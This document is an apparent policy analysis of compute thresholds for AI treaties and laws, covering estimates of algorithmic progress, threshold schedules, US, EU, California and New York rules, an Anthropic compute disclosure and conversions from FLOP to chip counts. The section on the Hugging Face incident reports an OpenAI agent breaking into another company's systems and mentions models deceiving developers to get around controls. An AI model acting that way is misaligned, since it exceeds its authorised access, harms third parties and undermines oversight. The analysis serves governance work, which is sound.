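The highest estimates measure something different, namely how quickly the smallest training run that can match a given score shrinks after a model first reaches it. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher took models from 2023 to 2025 and, at each score level, drew a line through those that set a new record for low compute. The median line falls 16-fold a year, and a weighted average of the lines falls nearly 60-fold. Scher's overall estimate was more cautious, at 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

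Some of these lines pass through only a handful of models, and the line for one score level implies that the compute needed to reach it fell 30,000-fold in one year. Critics objected that the headline number was driven by a few inefficient models, in particular Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers are thought to have made up for weak algorithms with a lot of compute. If the first model to reach a score used compute inefficiently, comparing it with the next one overstates algorithmic progress. For instance, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well on a fifth of the compute, a difference too large to attribute to one month of better algorithms.

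Leaving out Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 lowers the average from 57 to 44, while the median stays at 16. The objection weakens the 60-fold figure but does not reduce catch-up to threefold. Two other weaknesses remain. Companies keep the compute of many leading models secret, so an efficient early model may be missing from the data, which would make the later fall look steeper than it was. Developers have also become better at training for the tests.

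Catch-up is fast partly because small models can learn from large ones through *distillation*. In an early case, DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's ability for 3% of the compute. Distillation can't take a developer past the best existing teacher, so its effect on a treaty depends on the kind of threshold. Developers can keep training larger models above a reporting threshold and use them to teach smaller ones below it. A ban stops the supply of new teachers, so if its threshold stayed fixed, small models would probably approach the best pre-treaty models quickly and then improve more slowly beyond them.

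### Retraining old and new methods side by side

With experiments, researchers don't have to guess who had which algorithms when. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small language models with one modern component removed at a time and measured how much more compute each model needed to reach the same error. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The savings also overlapped, so the components together gave a 7.9-fold improvement over the older design, not the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the individual gains.

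They then trained old and new designs at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the standard language model before it, grew with scale. The LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as the transformer to reach a lenient error target, and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one. Extrapolated to 2023 compute budgets, the advantage is 352-fold. A corrected rule for dividing compute between model size and training text, known as Chinchilla scaling, contributes another factor of 3.7. The total efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023 is 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year, and these two changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

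Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran a similar comparison for 2019 to 2025. They paired each year's public training recipe with each year's public text collection and tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Replacing the oldest recipe and text with the newest reduced it about 15-fold over six years (1.57-fold a year), which is again less than the product of the separate gains.

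*nanochat*, a small public project, provides a rough check. It matches the 2019 model GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, compared with about $43,000 originally. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) splits this 600-fold saving into factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 2.5 for better use of the chips, and 40 for better algorithms and data. Only the last factor reduces FLOP, by 40-fold over seven years, or 1.7-fold a year. The split is the author's guess, but it fits the experiments.

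Side-by-side training controls for differences that trend studies have to assume don't matter, but these experiments were small. Patel and Han's largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, a millionth of a 10^25 FLOP threshold, and Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated across several orders of magnitude to estimate a yearly rate. Neither experiment covers reinforcement learning, which has driven much of the recent progress, or text that AI models write for training other models.

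| Estimate | What the researchers compared | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Recipes and text collections, retrained | 1.57 | 1.49–1.65 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Designs, retrained and extrapolated to 2023 budgets | 2.1 | none given |
| Ho and colleagues | Prediction error of published models | 3 | 1.5–64 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Length of tasks that agents finish | 3.5 | 2–40 |
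| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Joined test scores of the most capable models | 6 | 1–50 |
| Epoch AI | Best guess from all studies, with post-training | 10 | 2–50 |
| MIRI | Smallest run that matches a known score | 16–60 | 2–200 |

Patel and Han's narrow range covers only the noise in their small experiment, so it doesn't make 1.57 the most reliable figure for large models.

### Which rate applies to a frozen threshold

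The finding that gains depend on scale makes it harder to use a trend estimate in a treaty. The compute behind notable models grew about fourfold a year over the period the trend studies cover. If developers adopt the transformer once and then only build bigger versions of it, its lead over the LSTM keeps widening, and a trend study counts this as steady algorithmic progress even though the algorithm hasn't changed. In a calculation by Gundlach and colleagues, a series of ever larger modern models gains 63% a year when measured against the LSTM and nothing when measured against an ordinary transformer.

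A developer who must stay at 10^25 FLOP does not benefit from this widening. If the widening explains most of the measured progress, a frozen threshold loosens much more slowly than three- or sixfold a year.

The widening effect probably doesn't explain most of the recent progress. The comparison closest to a frozen threshold is in Ho's essay, between GPT-3 (2020) and gpt-oss-20b (2025). OpenAI trained both with about the same amount of compute, and the newer one does far better on a broad knowledge test. The difference amounts to a two- to fivefold gain a year, though some of it may come from larger teacher models. Ho also notes that capabilities had risen over the previous year without much growth in training compute. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December that the company trained most of its 2026 models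 with less than 10^26 FLOP. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, adds that AI companies probably compare each method with one from a few months earlier. Scale hardly changes in a few months, so their internal figures should contain little of the widening effect.

For a threshold near 10^25 FLOP, an algorithmic gain of two- to fivefold a year therefore looks better supported than either 1.57-fold or 60-fold, and tenfold is possible if post-training keeps improving quickly. The rate should be lower for small runs. In Davidson's hypothetical example, a method cuts the compute needed by a factor of 4 at 10^25 FLOP but only 1.1 at 10^20. Gundlach and colleagues think the total gain over a decade could be as little as 20-fold for runs of 10^16 FLOP, which is less than the gain from better hardware. A schedule that tracks capability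 well at 10^25 FLOP could therefore become too strict as the threshold falls, even if researchers keep up their pace.

### Five years of deadlock

Suppose the parties set a threshold of 10^25 FLOP and then fail to agree on a change for five years. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a run just below the threshold after five years will be as capable as one that would have needed 3^5 = 243 times as much compute at the start, or about 2.4 × 10^27 FLOP. If efficiency grows sixfold each year, the factor is 6^5 = 7,776, and the equivalent run is about 7.8 × 10^28 FLOP.

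To prevent this, the parties would have to divide the threshold by the yearly gain *a* every year, a cut of 1 − 1/*a*. The yearly cut would be 36% for a 1.57-fold gain, 67% for threefold, 83% for sixfold and 90% for tenfold.

A treaty has to state in advance how fast its threshold will fall. If it divides the threshold by *r* each year while algorithmic efficiency actually grows by a factor of *a*, then after *t* years the threshold is off by a factor of (*a*/*r*)^*t*. The table shows this error after five years.

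| Schedule | Threshold after five years | True gain 1.57 | True gain 3 | True gain 6 | True gain 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 10^25 FLOP | 9.5 times too loose | 243 times too loose | 7,776 times too loose | 100,000 times too loose |
| Halves each year | 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP | 3.4 times too strict | 7.6 times too loose | 243 times too loose | 3,125 times too loose |
| Falls threefold | 4.1 × 10^22 FLOP | 25 times too strict | correct | 32 times too loose | 412 times too loose |
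| Falls sixfold | 1.3 × 10^21 FLOP | 815 times too strict | 32 times too strict | correct | 13 times too loose |

Freezing the threshold is equivalent to assuming a gain of 1, which is lower than every central estimate. Dividing the threshold by *r* each year misses by a smaller factor than freezing it whenever the true gain is above the square root of *r*. Halving it each year does better than freezing if the gain is above 1.41, which it is even at Patel and Han's rate. Dividing it by three does better if the gain is above 1.73, and dividing it by six if the gain is above 2.45. The evidence is therefore strong that the threshold should fall, but much weaker on whether it should fall by a half or by five-sixths each year.

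Deciding how much worse it is to miss a danger than to impose an excessive burden gives the parties little help in choosing how fast the threshold should fall. It does affect the rate when they don't know how fast algorithms improve, because an error in the rate compounds. Suppose they know exactly where danger starts today, accept Ho's interval of 2- to 50-fold improvement a year, and regard a missed danger as nine times as bad as an excessive burden. They should then tolerate a 10% chance that the schedule is too slow, which means cutting the threshold fiftyfold every year. After five years, the threshold would be 3 × 10^16 FLOP, which a single A100 chip could perform in less than two minutes. No inspector could enforce that threshold, which is far below the range anyone has measured, and nobody has evidence that runs of that size could become dangerous. Parties who lean towards caution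 would do better to choose a somewhat faster schedule than their central estimate implies and stop it at a floor.

The pace also changes. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that its index of the best models grew 90% faster after April 2024 than before. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined 13 OpenAI models and found that a measure of their prediction error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Both series include the effect of extra compute, so neither isolates the effect of better algorithms. They still give a reason not to derive one rate from old data and fix it for the length of a deadlock.

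The parties could agree on a procedure for adjusting the threshold instead of a fixed rate. Each year, a technical body would train models with an old recipe and a current one, using the same amount of compute for each, and the threshold would fall by the measured gain, within a minimum and a maximum. The body would need the companies' real methods, which they guard closely, although the draft by Scher and colleagues would already require developers to submit training code for runs above its monitoring threshold. It would also need to train at fairly large scale, since small experiments appear to understate the gain. A state that wanted a different threshold would have a strong reason to dispute the choice of test, so the parties should settle it before a deadlock begins.

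### Whether progress would continue under a treaty

All these rates come from a period without an AI treaty. Researchers need compute for experiments, so limits on compute might slow the progress that loosens a frozen threshold.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 innovations behind two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates how much compute researchers used to develop each one. The experiments for the original transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, or 1/250,000 of a 10^25 FLOP training run. Capping each project at either the compute used to train GPT-2 or eight high-end H100 chips would still have allowed about half of the innovations. Nine needed hardly any compute because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics.

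Barnett's caps are far stricter than a treaty threshold because they limit all the experiments in a project, while the draft treaties limit single training runs. Under a treaty threshold, a laboratory can run thousands of small experiments without any of them crossing 10^24 FLOP. It could run even more if a ban on larger runs freed up its chips.

His figures leave out failed experiments, the later work of proving a method at large scale, and the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI, so they understate how much compute innovation takes. On the other hand, researchers who had less compute would use it more carefully and look for ideas that take little compute to test. Among innovations that used a significant amount of compute, the requirement rose about 2.5-fold a year. On that trend, the typical one would take 10^24 FLOP in 2028, and the ban threshold in the draft by Scher and colleagues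 would then start to affect research directly.

Gundlach and colleagues expect compute limits to have a larger effect than Barnett expects, because a method that helps only at large scale may look useless in a small test. Chinchilla scaling is an example. Researchers had estimated the earlier rule partly from models that were too small, and the mistake mattered little until training runs grew. A ban on large runs would keep developers from discovering such methods as well as from using them.

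Whitfill and colleagues model the rate of algorithmic progress as proportional to the growth rate of compute for experiments, because each new idea is harder to find than the last. If that growth rate halved, their estimate of progress would drop from 3.5-fold a year to about 1.9-fold (the square root of 3.5), and a frozen threshold would loosen 23-fold over five years instead of 525-fold. If compute for experiments stopped growing, progress would continue but get slower every year. A treaty that limits only large runs might therefore change the rate of progress very little, while one that also limits the supply of chips could change it a great deal.

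The model assumes that compute, not the number of researchers, limits progress, which may stop being true if AI systems take over much of the research. Patel and Han report a suggestion by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that automated researchers could try many versions of the training data and keep what works. Data gave the larger gain in Patel and Han's experiment, and a treaty that limits big runs would still allow such tests.

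The remaining option is to restrict algorithm research, as Scher and colleagues propose. If their restrictions kept the yearly gain from better algorithms below a factor of 1.7, a threshold that fell threefold a year would end up further from the right level than a frozen one, and halving it each year would be safer. Inspectors would struggle to confirm that the restrictions were working, because they would mostly be monitoring chips, and that monitoring would have picked up almost no sign of a quarter of the innovations Barnett studied.

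## Observation: what fixed AI thresholds in force have caught and missed

If algorithms keep improving, increasingly capable models should fall below a fixed threshold, and recent laws make it possible to check this. Since 2023 the United States, the European Union, California and New York have each written a compute threshold into law, and apparently none has changed its number. These laws are useful evidence of which models a fixed threshold misses. But because they impose reporting and safety duties and don't ban any training run, they don't show how many developers would hide their work or move abroad to escape a strict limit.

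### Who can change the numbers

| Law | Threshold | Main duties above it | Who can change the number | Changed by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (US, 2023) | 10^26 | Report the run and safety test results to the government | Secretary of Commerce | No, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 |
| AI Act (EU, 2024) | 10^25 | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents | European Commission, unless the Parliament or Council objects | Apparently not |
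| SB 53 (California, 2025) | 10^26 | Publish a transparency report, report critical incidents | State legislature, with yearly advice from a state department | No |
| RAISE Act (New York, 2025) | 10^26 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents | State legislature | Apparently not |

The American order set 10^26 FLOP as a placeholder until the Secretary of Commerce defined which models developers had to report. The Secretary was also supposed to update that definition regularly, but the department never issued a final one in the roughly fifteen months the order lasted. The first model that Epoch AI estimates used more than 10^26 FLOP, xAI's Grok-3, came out in February 2025, the month after the order was revoked. So the order may not have covered any model on the market while it was in force, although it also required reports on planned runs.

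The EU's threshold is ten times lower, and the EU counts more operations towards it. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, the total includes all computing meant to improve a model before release, even the generation of synthetic data. A developer who uses a large model to write training text for a small one must add that computing to the small model's total. This partly closes the gap that distillation opens. The Commission can also apply the same duties to a model below 10^25 if it judges the model equally capable.

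Article 51(3) of the Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect changes in the state of the art, such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, while more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it. The article doesn't specify which should prevail, so the Commission would have to choose each time.

California lawmakers considered a faster procedure in an earlier version of SB 53, which would have let the state's Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. A California Assembly analysis records that the legislature replaced this power with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology. The first are due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. Public.Law's *Business and Professions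 Code section 22757.14* shows that the department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. All three criteria favour a FLOP count over a measure of capability.

Even if the department recommends a new number on time, the change will probably take another year. California bills usually take effect the following January, and a faster start needs a two-thirds vote or emergency powers (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). The original number would then apply until January 2028, two years after the law came into force.

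AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts New York and Illinois as the other two states with laws of this kind, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as the inspiration for both. When governments borrow from one another's rules, an old threshold can stay in place. The 10^26 threshold in the 2023 US order reappeared in California two years later, and California's department must now ensure that its definitions reflect "widely accepted national and international standards". If other governments still use 10^26, that is an argument for keeping it.

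None of these governments needed unanimous consent to change its threshold. In the United States, a single official could have done it. A treaty body that acts by consensus would face more obstacles, so a threshold with no automatic schedule for changing it would probably stay where it is even if nobody tried to block a revision.

### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

Companies usually keep training compute secret, so it is hard to know which models a threshold misses. Anthropic gave part of the answer on 4 December 2026, when it disclosed that it had trained most of that year's Claude models with less than 10^26 FLOP. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) attributes the statement to Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer. Sam McCandlish added that some of these models had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. IT之家 reports that he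 thinks outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude.

McCandlish clarified that the figure includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the web forum LessWrong. SB 53 also counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so if the figure had covered only pre-training, the models' total compute might still have exceeded California's threshold.

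An earlier disclosure also supports this. In 2025 Anthropic sent the business professor Ethan Mollick a note saying that Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the note. At the rental prices that Heim and Koessler assumed, that sum buys several times 10^25 FLOP, which would exceed the EU's threshold but not California's. Anthropic also told Mollick that future models would be much bigger, but most of the 2026 models stayed under 10^26.

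Anthropic did not publish a compute total for any individual model, so outsiders can't tell how many fall between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, or whether some fall below both. The statement is also consistent with its strongest models being above 10^26. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guesses that one of them, Fable 5.0, used about 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that methods developed since then would cut this to about 10^26. If he is right, a model that used about three times California's threshold could be retrained at the threshold within a year, and slightly more progress would bring it below.

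backslashN calls the disclosure really bad news for proposed treaties that depend on verifying compute, because inspectors might not be watching the smaller groups of chips that now suffice for a leading model. Another commenter concludes that a pause in AI development could not last as long as its planners had assumed, since covert projects would be easier. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. His point limits what anyone can infer from the disclosure. It shows that models near the frontier can fit under 10^26, but not that those models are dangerous enough for a treaty to ban.

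The disclosure weakens the common assumption that outside estimates of compute are enough to enforce a threshold. If those estimates were typically too high for Claude, a regulator who relied on them would have believed that the law covered models it missed. Treaty inspectors would need records from the developer or its data centre.

### Why Anthropic wants a threshold of 10^25

Anthropic supported SB 53 and its 10^26 threshold as a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for models from large developers. IT之家 reports several reasons that McCandlish gives for the change:

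- Compute tracks the advance of AI capabilities less closely than people expected, because many recent gains came from better algorithms.
- AI systems are taking over more of the research on algorithms, so capabilities may improve faster even if training runs don't get much bigger.
- A threshold of 10^26 on its own can miss capable models.

He also thinks rules should consider what a model can do and how much AI is speeding up research, not only the size of a single training run. These additions would help a regulator that can act, but they are harder to put into a default rule. A deadlocked treaty body could easily apply a schedule for a FLOP threshold, but its members would probably dispute any judgement about capability.

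The proposal is more credible because it would probably burden Anthropic more than most of its rivals. McCandlish believes his company trains more efficiently than they do, so a larger share of its models may fall below 10^26, and he considers it reasonable for the law to cover those models. But a company that already publishes safety frameworks gives up little by accepting a reporting duty for more models. It would give up far more under a ban at the same threshold, so its support for a reporting duty does not indicate that it would support a ban.

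*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responds to a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that companies agree on limits based on *pretraining loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Each company would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Unlike a FLOP limit, this kind of limit would not loosen as pretraining became more efficient. But the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, which can make a model much more capable at science or programming without changing its pretraining loss. Kaplan therefore thinks a complete system would have to make up for the measure's weaknesses.

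### The Hugging Face incident and two reporting laws

In July 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The EU and California had different thresholds at the time. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) explains that the incident was reportable under the EU's AI Act. California's SB 53 did not cover it, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

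McCandlish attributes the gap in California to the 10^26 threshold. If the model involved was trained with less compute than that, that alone would have kept the incident outside SB 53. But he says Anthropic doesn't know other developers' training figures, so he must be relying on someone else's information about OpenAI's model.

The wording of SB 53 is another possible explanation. A developer has to report only a "critical safety incident". The statute mostly limits this term to death, injury and catastrophic harm, though it also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk. A break-in that hurt nobody might therefore have gone unreported even if the model had been well above 10^26. The EU's law has a different definition of an incident as well as a different threshold, so comparing the two outcomes doesn't isolate the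 effect of the threshold. Herbosch also warns that future incidents may not be reportable in the EU, despite its lower threshold.

The incident is therefore moderate evidence that the 10^26 threshold had become too high. It shows that a model able to break into another company's systems could cause an incident that the law doesn't cover, and McCandlish's explanation fits the disclosure about Claude. The evidence would be much stronger if OpenAI published the model's total training compute.

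The incident quickly had political effects. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*), a law it had opposed before it passed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The state's Attorney General opened an investigation in September and later subpoenaed the company (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). Under SB 53, the state would normally have learned of a reportable incident within 15 days. Officials can therefore recover some of the information that a reporting threshold misses, though later and with more effort. If a ban threshold misses a dangerous model, they have no similar way to recover once the model has spread.

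In November a group of experts advising the state went further. Their recommendations include wider incident reporting, baseline standards for all AI companies, and a power to cap the use of AI that designs its own successors, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the governor-elect has promised to work on them with the legislature from January. It took a public failure to prompt these efforts, and a treaty that depended on the same trigger would correct its threshold only after something had gone wrong.

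### The complaint that the EU's number is too low

The best-known early criticism of the EU's threshold is *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, by another co-founder of Anthropic (Clark, 2024). It compared the cost of reaching the EU and American thresholds. Clark thought that very few American companies had spent $100 million on a single training run, roughly what 10^26 FLOP required, but that many had spent more than $10 million. He guessed that Mistral, a French developer, had also spent more than $10 million. He therefore predicted that the EU would have to regulate far more companies than its lawmakers expected.

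Clark's evidence was about burden. He estimated how many developers could afford a run of 10^25 FLOP, but did not try to show that their models were harmless. McCandlish's evidence is about capable models that a higher threshold misses. Both can be right, because a frozen threshold burdens more developers over time while also letting more risk through. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, have since strengthened the evidence for Clark's concern by forecasting how many models will exceed various thresholds up to 2028.

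Some commentators expected even a threshold of 10^26 to cover too much eventually. The law firm Orrick warned of "scope creep" in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), as cheaper computing and larger investments carried more models over the threshold. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* similarly argues that the law's value depends on continued updates to the definition of a frontier model. A year later, the more visible problem was that many of one leading company's models had stayed below the threshold. Orrick's forecast could still be right, since other developers may have crossed the threshold in growing numbers, but this company's case shows that a frozen threshold can miss leading models before it burdens small firms.

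SB 53 partly answers Clark's objection. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to the National Law Review. Anthropic's proposal for a 10^25 FLOP threshold also concerns large developers. Lawmakers who include such a condition can lower the FLOP threshold as algorithms improve without bringing start-ups and universities under the strictest rules.

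A treaty could borrow this revenue test for reporting, but it would work badly for a ban. A military laboratory has no revenue, and a state could place a dangerous project in a new company with none yet. A ban meant to stop every run above a certain capability can't exempt organisations for being small.

### How the defaults would have moved 10^26

The American order introduced the 10^26 threshold in October 2023, 37 months before Anthropic's disclosure. This table shows what the threshold would have been in December 2026 if a default rule had moved it from the start.

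| Default since October 2023 | Threshold in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Rises 1.39-fold a year | 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Frozen | 10^26 FLOP |
| Halves each year | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Falls threefold a year | 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Falls sixfold a year | 4.0 × 10^23 FLOP |

The rising threshold would have missed every Claude model that the frozen one missed, and it would barely have covered Fable 5.0 if Nesov's guess is right. Halving the threshold each year instead would have brought it close to the 10^25 that Anthropic now recommends. When Anthropic first recommended that figure, in June 2026, the tenfold cut worked out to about 2.4-fold for each year since the order. That rate is near the lower end of the two- to fivefold yearly gain that looks best supported for runs of about this size.

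A threefold fall would have taken the threshold below the EU's, and a sixfold fall would have taken it below the 10^24 at which Scher and colleagues would ban training. No one has shown that a reporting duty needs to reach that low in 2026. The faster schedules look too strict here partly because the starting point was lenient. In 2023 the threshold was above the training compute of every model Epoch AI had recorded, so some of the early cuts would only have brought it down to the level of existing models. If a treaty started with a threshold its parties already considered strict, that threshold would have less room to fall before it covered harmless runs.

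## Estimates: how many developers and chips a stricter threshold brings under verification

No law in force imposes a strict threshold, so analysts have to estimate how much of a burden one would be. They forecast how many models will exceed a given number of FLOP, work out the cost of each training run and the number of chips it uses, and compare the total with the staff available to check it.

### How many models each threshold covers

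Kumar and Manning's April 2025 forecast starts from the world's total AI compute, which they expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year. That rate is a weighted average of 3.4-fold, from a detailed analysis of chip supply, and 6.3-fold, from historical data, with three times as much weight on the lower figure. They assumed that developers would use 40% of this compute to train models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

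Kumar and Manning then divided the training compute among models of different sizes. Between 2017 and 2023, the models in each size band together used roughly ten times as much compute as models a tenth as large, and they assumed this would continue. They let the largest run take between 5% and 50% of each year's training compute, and added models to each size band until its share of the compute was used up. They repeated this 1,000 times to get a median and a 90% range for each year.

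| Models above | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10^27 FLOP | 0 | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |

In a backtest on 2020–2023, every actual count fell inside the method's predicted range, although some ranges were wide. The range for models above 10^23 FLOP by the end of 2023 was 36 to 128, and the actual count was 54.

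Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) starts from the budget of the largest training run. It projects about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 (10 in its conservative scenario, 80 in its aggressive one) and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The median of 30 is close to Kumar and Manning's 24. Both forecasts extrapolate from Epoch AI's database of notable models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts would be.

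The latest detailed count, whose newest entries date from mid-2025, fits the forecast well at 10^25 FLOP and less well at 10^26. Epoch AI identified 33 models at or above 10^25 and could not rule out another 22. Only two appeared to exceed 10^26, and the estimate for one of those, Claude Opus 4, was speculative. Grok 4, which Epoch AI still listed in 2026 as the largest known training run at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, brings the total to three, the bottom of the forecast range for the end of 2025. Since Anthropic kept most of its 2026 models below 10^26, this year's total may also be near or below the bottom of its forecast range.

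The shortfall may have arisen partly because developers looked for better methods before paying for bigger runs. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes large companies using a great deal of compute on experiments to find the best training recipe. Neither forecast accounts for this choice. If developers use better algorithms to keep their runs small, a frozen threshold will burden fewer of them than the forecasts suggest.

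A count of models also overstates the number of organisations involved. The 33 models on Epoch AI's list come from 12 developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of the models. The other nine developers include Mistral, which Clark had guessed the EU's threshold would cover, and the Saudi oil company Aramco.

Epoch AI counted 33 models above 10^25 FLOP and, around the same time, knew of at least 324 that were probably above 10^23. Lowering the threshold from 10^25 to 10^23 would therefore have covered about ten times as many models. The true multiple is probably higher, because smaller models attract less attention and their developers may never announce them.

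### Who gains from cheaper training

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe training as two conversions. Money buys compute, at a rate that depends on the hardware, and compute produces performance, at a rate that depends on the algorithms:

*b* = *f*_h(*i*) and *p* = *f*_a(*b*), so *p* = *f*_a(*f*_h(*i*))

Here *i* is the investment in dollars, *b* is the compute it buys and *p* is the model's performance. When either function improves, a developer needs less money to reach a given performance, so more organisations can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the *access effect*. Training a model to classify a standard set of images with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017, but only $5 by 2021. Pilz and colleagues also describe a *performance effect*, in which the same improvement lets every developer get more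 performance from an unchanged budget. The largest spenders benefit too, so they usually stay ahead and reach new capabilities first.

Dangerous capabilities would therefore tend to appear first in the models of a few rich developers and spread to others later. Pilz and colleagues conclude that overseeing the largest developers can address the most severe risks, at least temporarily, and that governments should use that time to prepare for wider access.

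A threshold that rises with the largest training run would keep those leading developers under oversight and release the developers behind them. It would also keep the workload steady. Kumar and Manning estimate that a threshold set at a tenth of the largest run would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models each year until 2028. But training compute for leading language models is growing about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), so the threshold would have to rise about 125-fold over three years of deadlock.

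Whether that is acceptable depends on what the leaders can do with their head start. In cybersecurity, they might use their stronger models to find and fix vulnerabilities before anyone with a weaker model can exploit them. Pilz and colleagues warn that biotechnology may favour the attacker so heavily that even a much better model would be a poor defence. The tenth developer to reach such a capability is as much of a concern as the first, so the threshold has to fall as access spreads.

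Price-performance affects only the first conversion, from money to compute. Cheaper chips therefore let more organisations afford a run of 10^25 FLOP but don't change the performance of the resulting model, *f*_a(10^25). Total risk can still grow, because accidents and misuse become more likely when more developers can train a dangerous model.

Raising the threshold to match chip prices would not reduce the inspectors' work much. Epoch AI expects spending on the largest run to triple each year, and its forecast depends far more on that spending than on hardware. A threshold that rose 1.39-fold a year would be 2.7 times higher after three years, while the largest run would be 125 times bigger if it kept growing at the current rate.

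### From FLOP to chips

Inspectors look for chips and data centres, so a threshold in FLOP has to be converted into a number of chips. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can perform about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second at 16-bit precision. Training runs typically achieve between 20% and 60% of that maximum. At 40%, a chip does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, or 3.5 × 10^21 in a run of 100 days. Dividing the threshold by that figure gives the number of chips needed to reach it in 100 days.

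| Threshold | H100s for a 100-day run | Price of the hardware | Households using as much power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 | $700 million–$1.4 billion | 36,000 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2,900 | $70–140 million | 3,600 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 290 | $7–14 million | 360 |
| 10^23 FLOP | 29 | $700,000–$1.4 million | 36 |
| 10^22 FLOP | 3 | $70,000–$140,000 | 4 |

The prices use Epoch AI's range of $24,000 to $48,000 per chip, including servers and networking. The power figures are rougher estimates, scaled down from the largest known data centre, which according to Epoch AI has the computing power of 700,000 H100s and a capacity of 1.1 gigawatts. The comparisons with homes use Epoch AI's figure of 1.9 gigawatts for the power used by about 1.5 million American homes.

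A cluster for 10^26 FLOP uses as much electricity as a town, while one for 10^22 would fit in an office. As chips improve, the cluster needed for a given run shrinks, so inspection gets harder even if the threshold stays the same. Epoch AI expects the performance of leading chips to rise about 1.4-fold a year, so a run of 10^24 FLOP that takes 290 chips today would take about 54 in five years.

To handle small clusters, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues also limits hardware. It prohibits anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (about $500,000 in 2025) outside a monitored facility. MIRI calculates that 16 chips would need 730 days to reach the draft's ban threshold of 10^24 FLOP, an unprecedentedly long run that might be detected. This assumes each chip performs about 10^15 useful operations per second, which is plausible with 8-bit arithmetic. At the slower rate in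 the table, the run would take nearly five years.

The other thresholds in the draft fit the 16-chip limit less well. In about 18 days, 16 chips can perform 10^22 FLOP, the level at which monitoring begins. The draft also bans post-training above 10^23 FLOP, even for models that existed before the treaty, and 16 chips would reach that level in about six months. Both rules therefore depend partly on developers declaring what they do.

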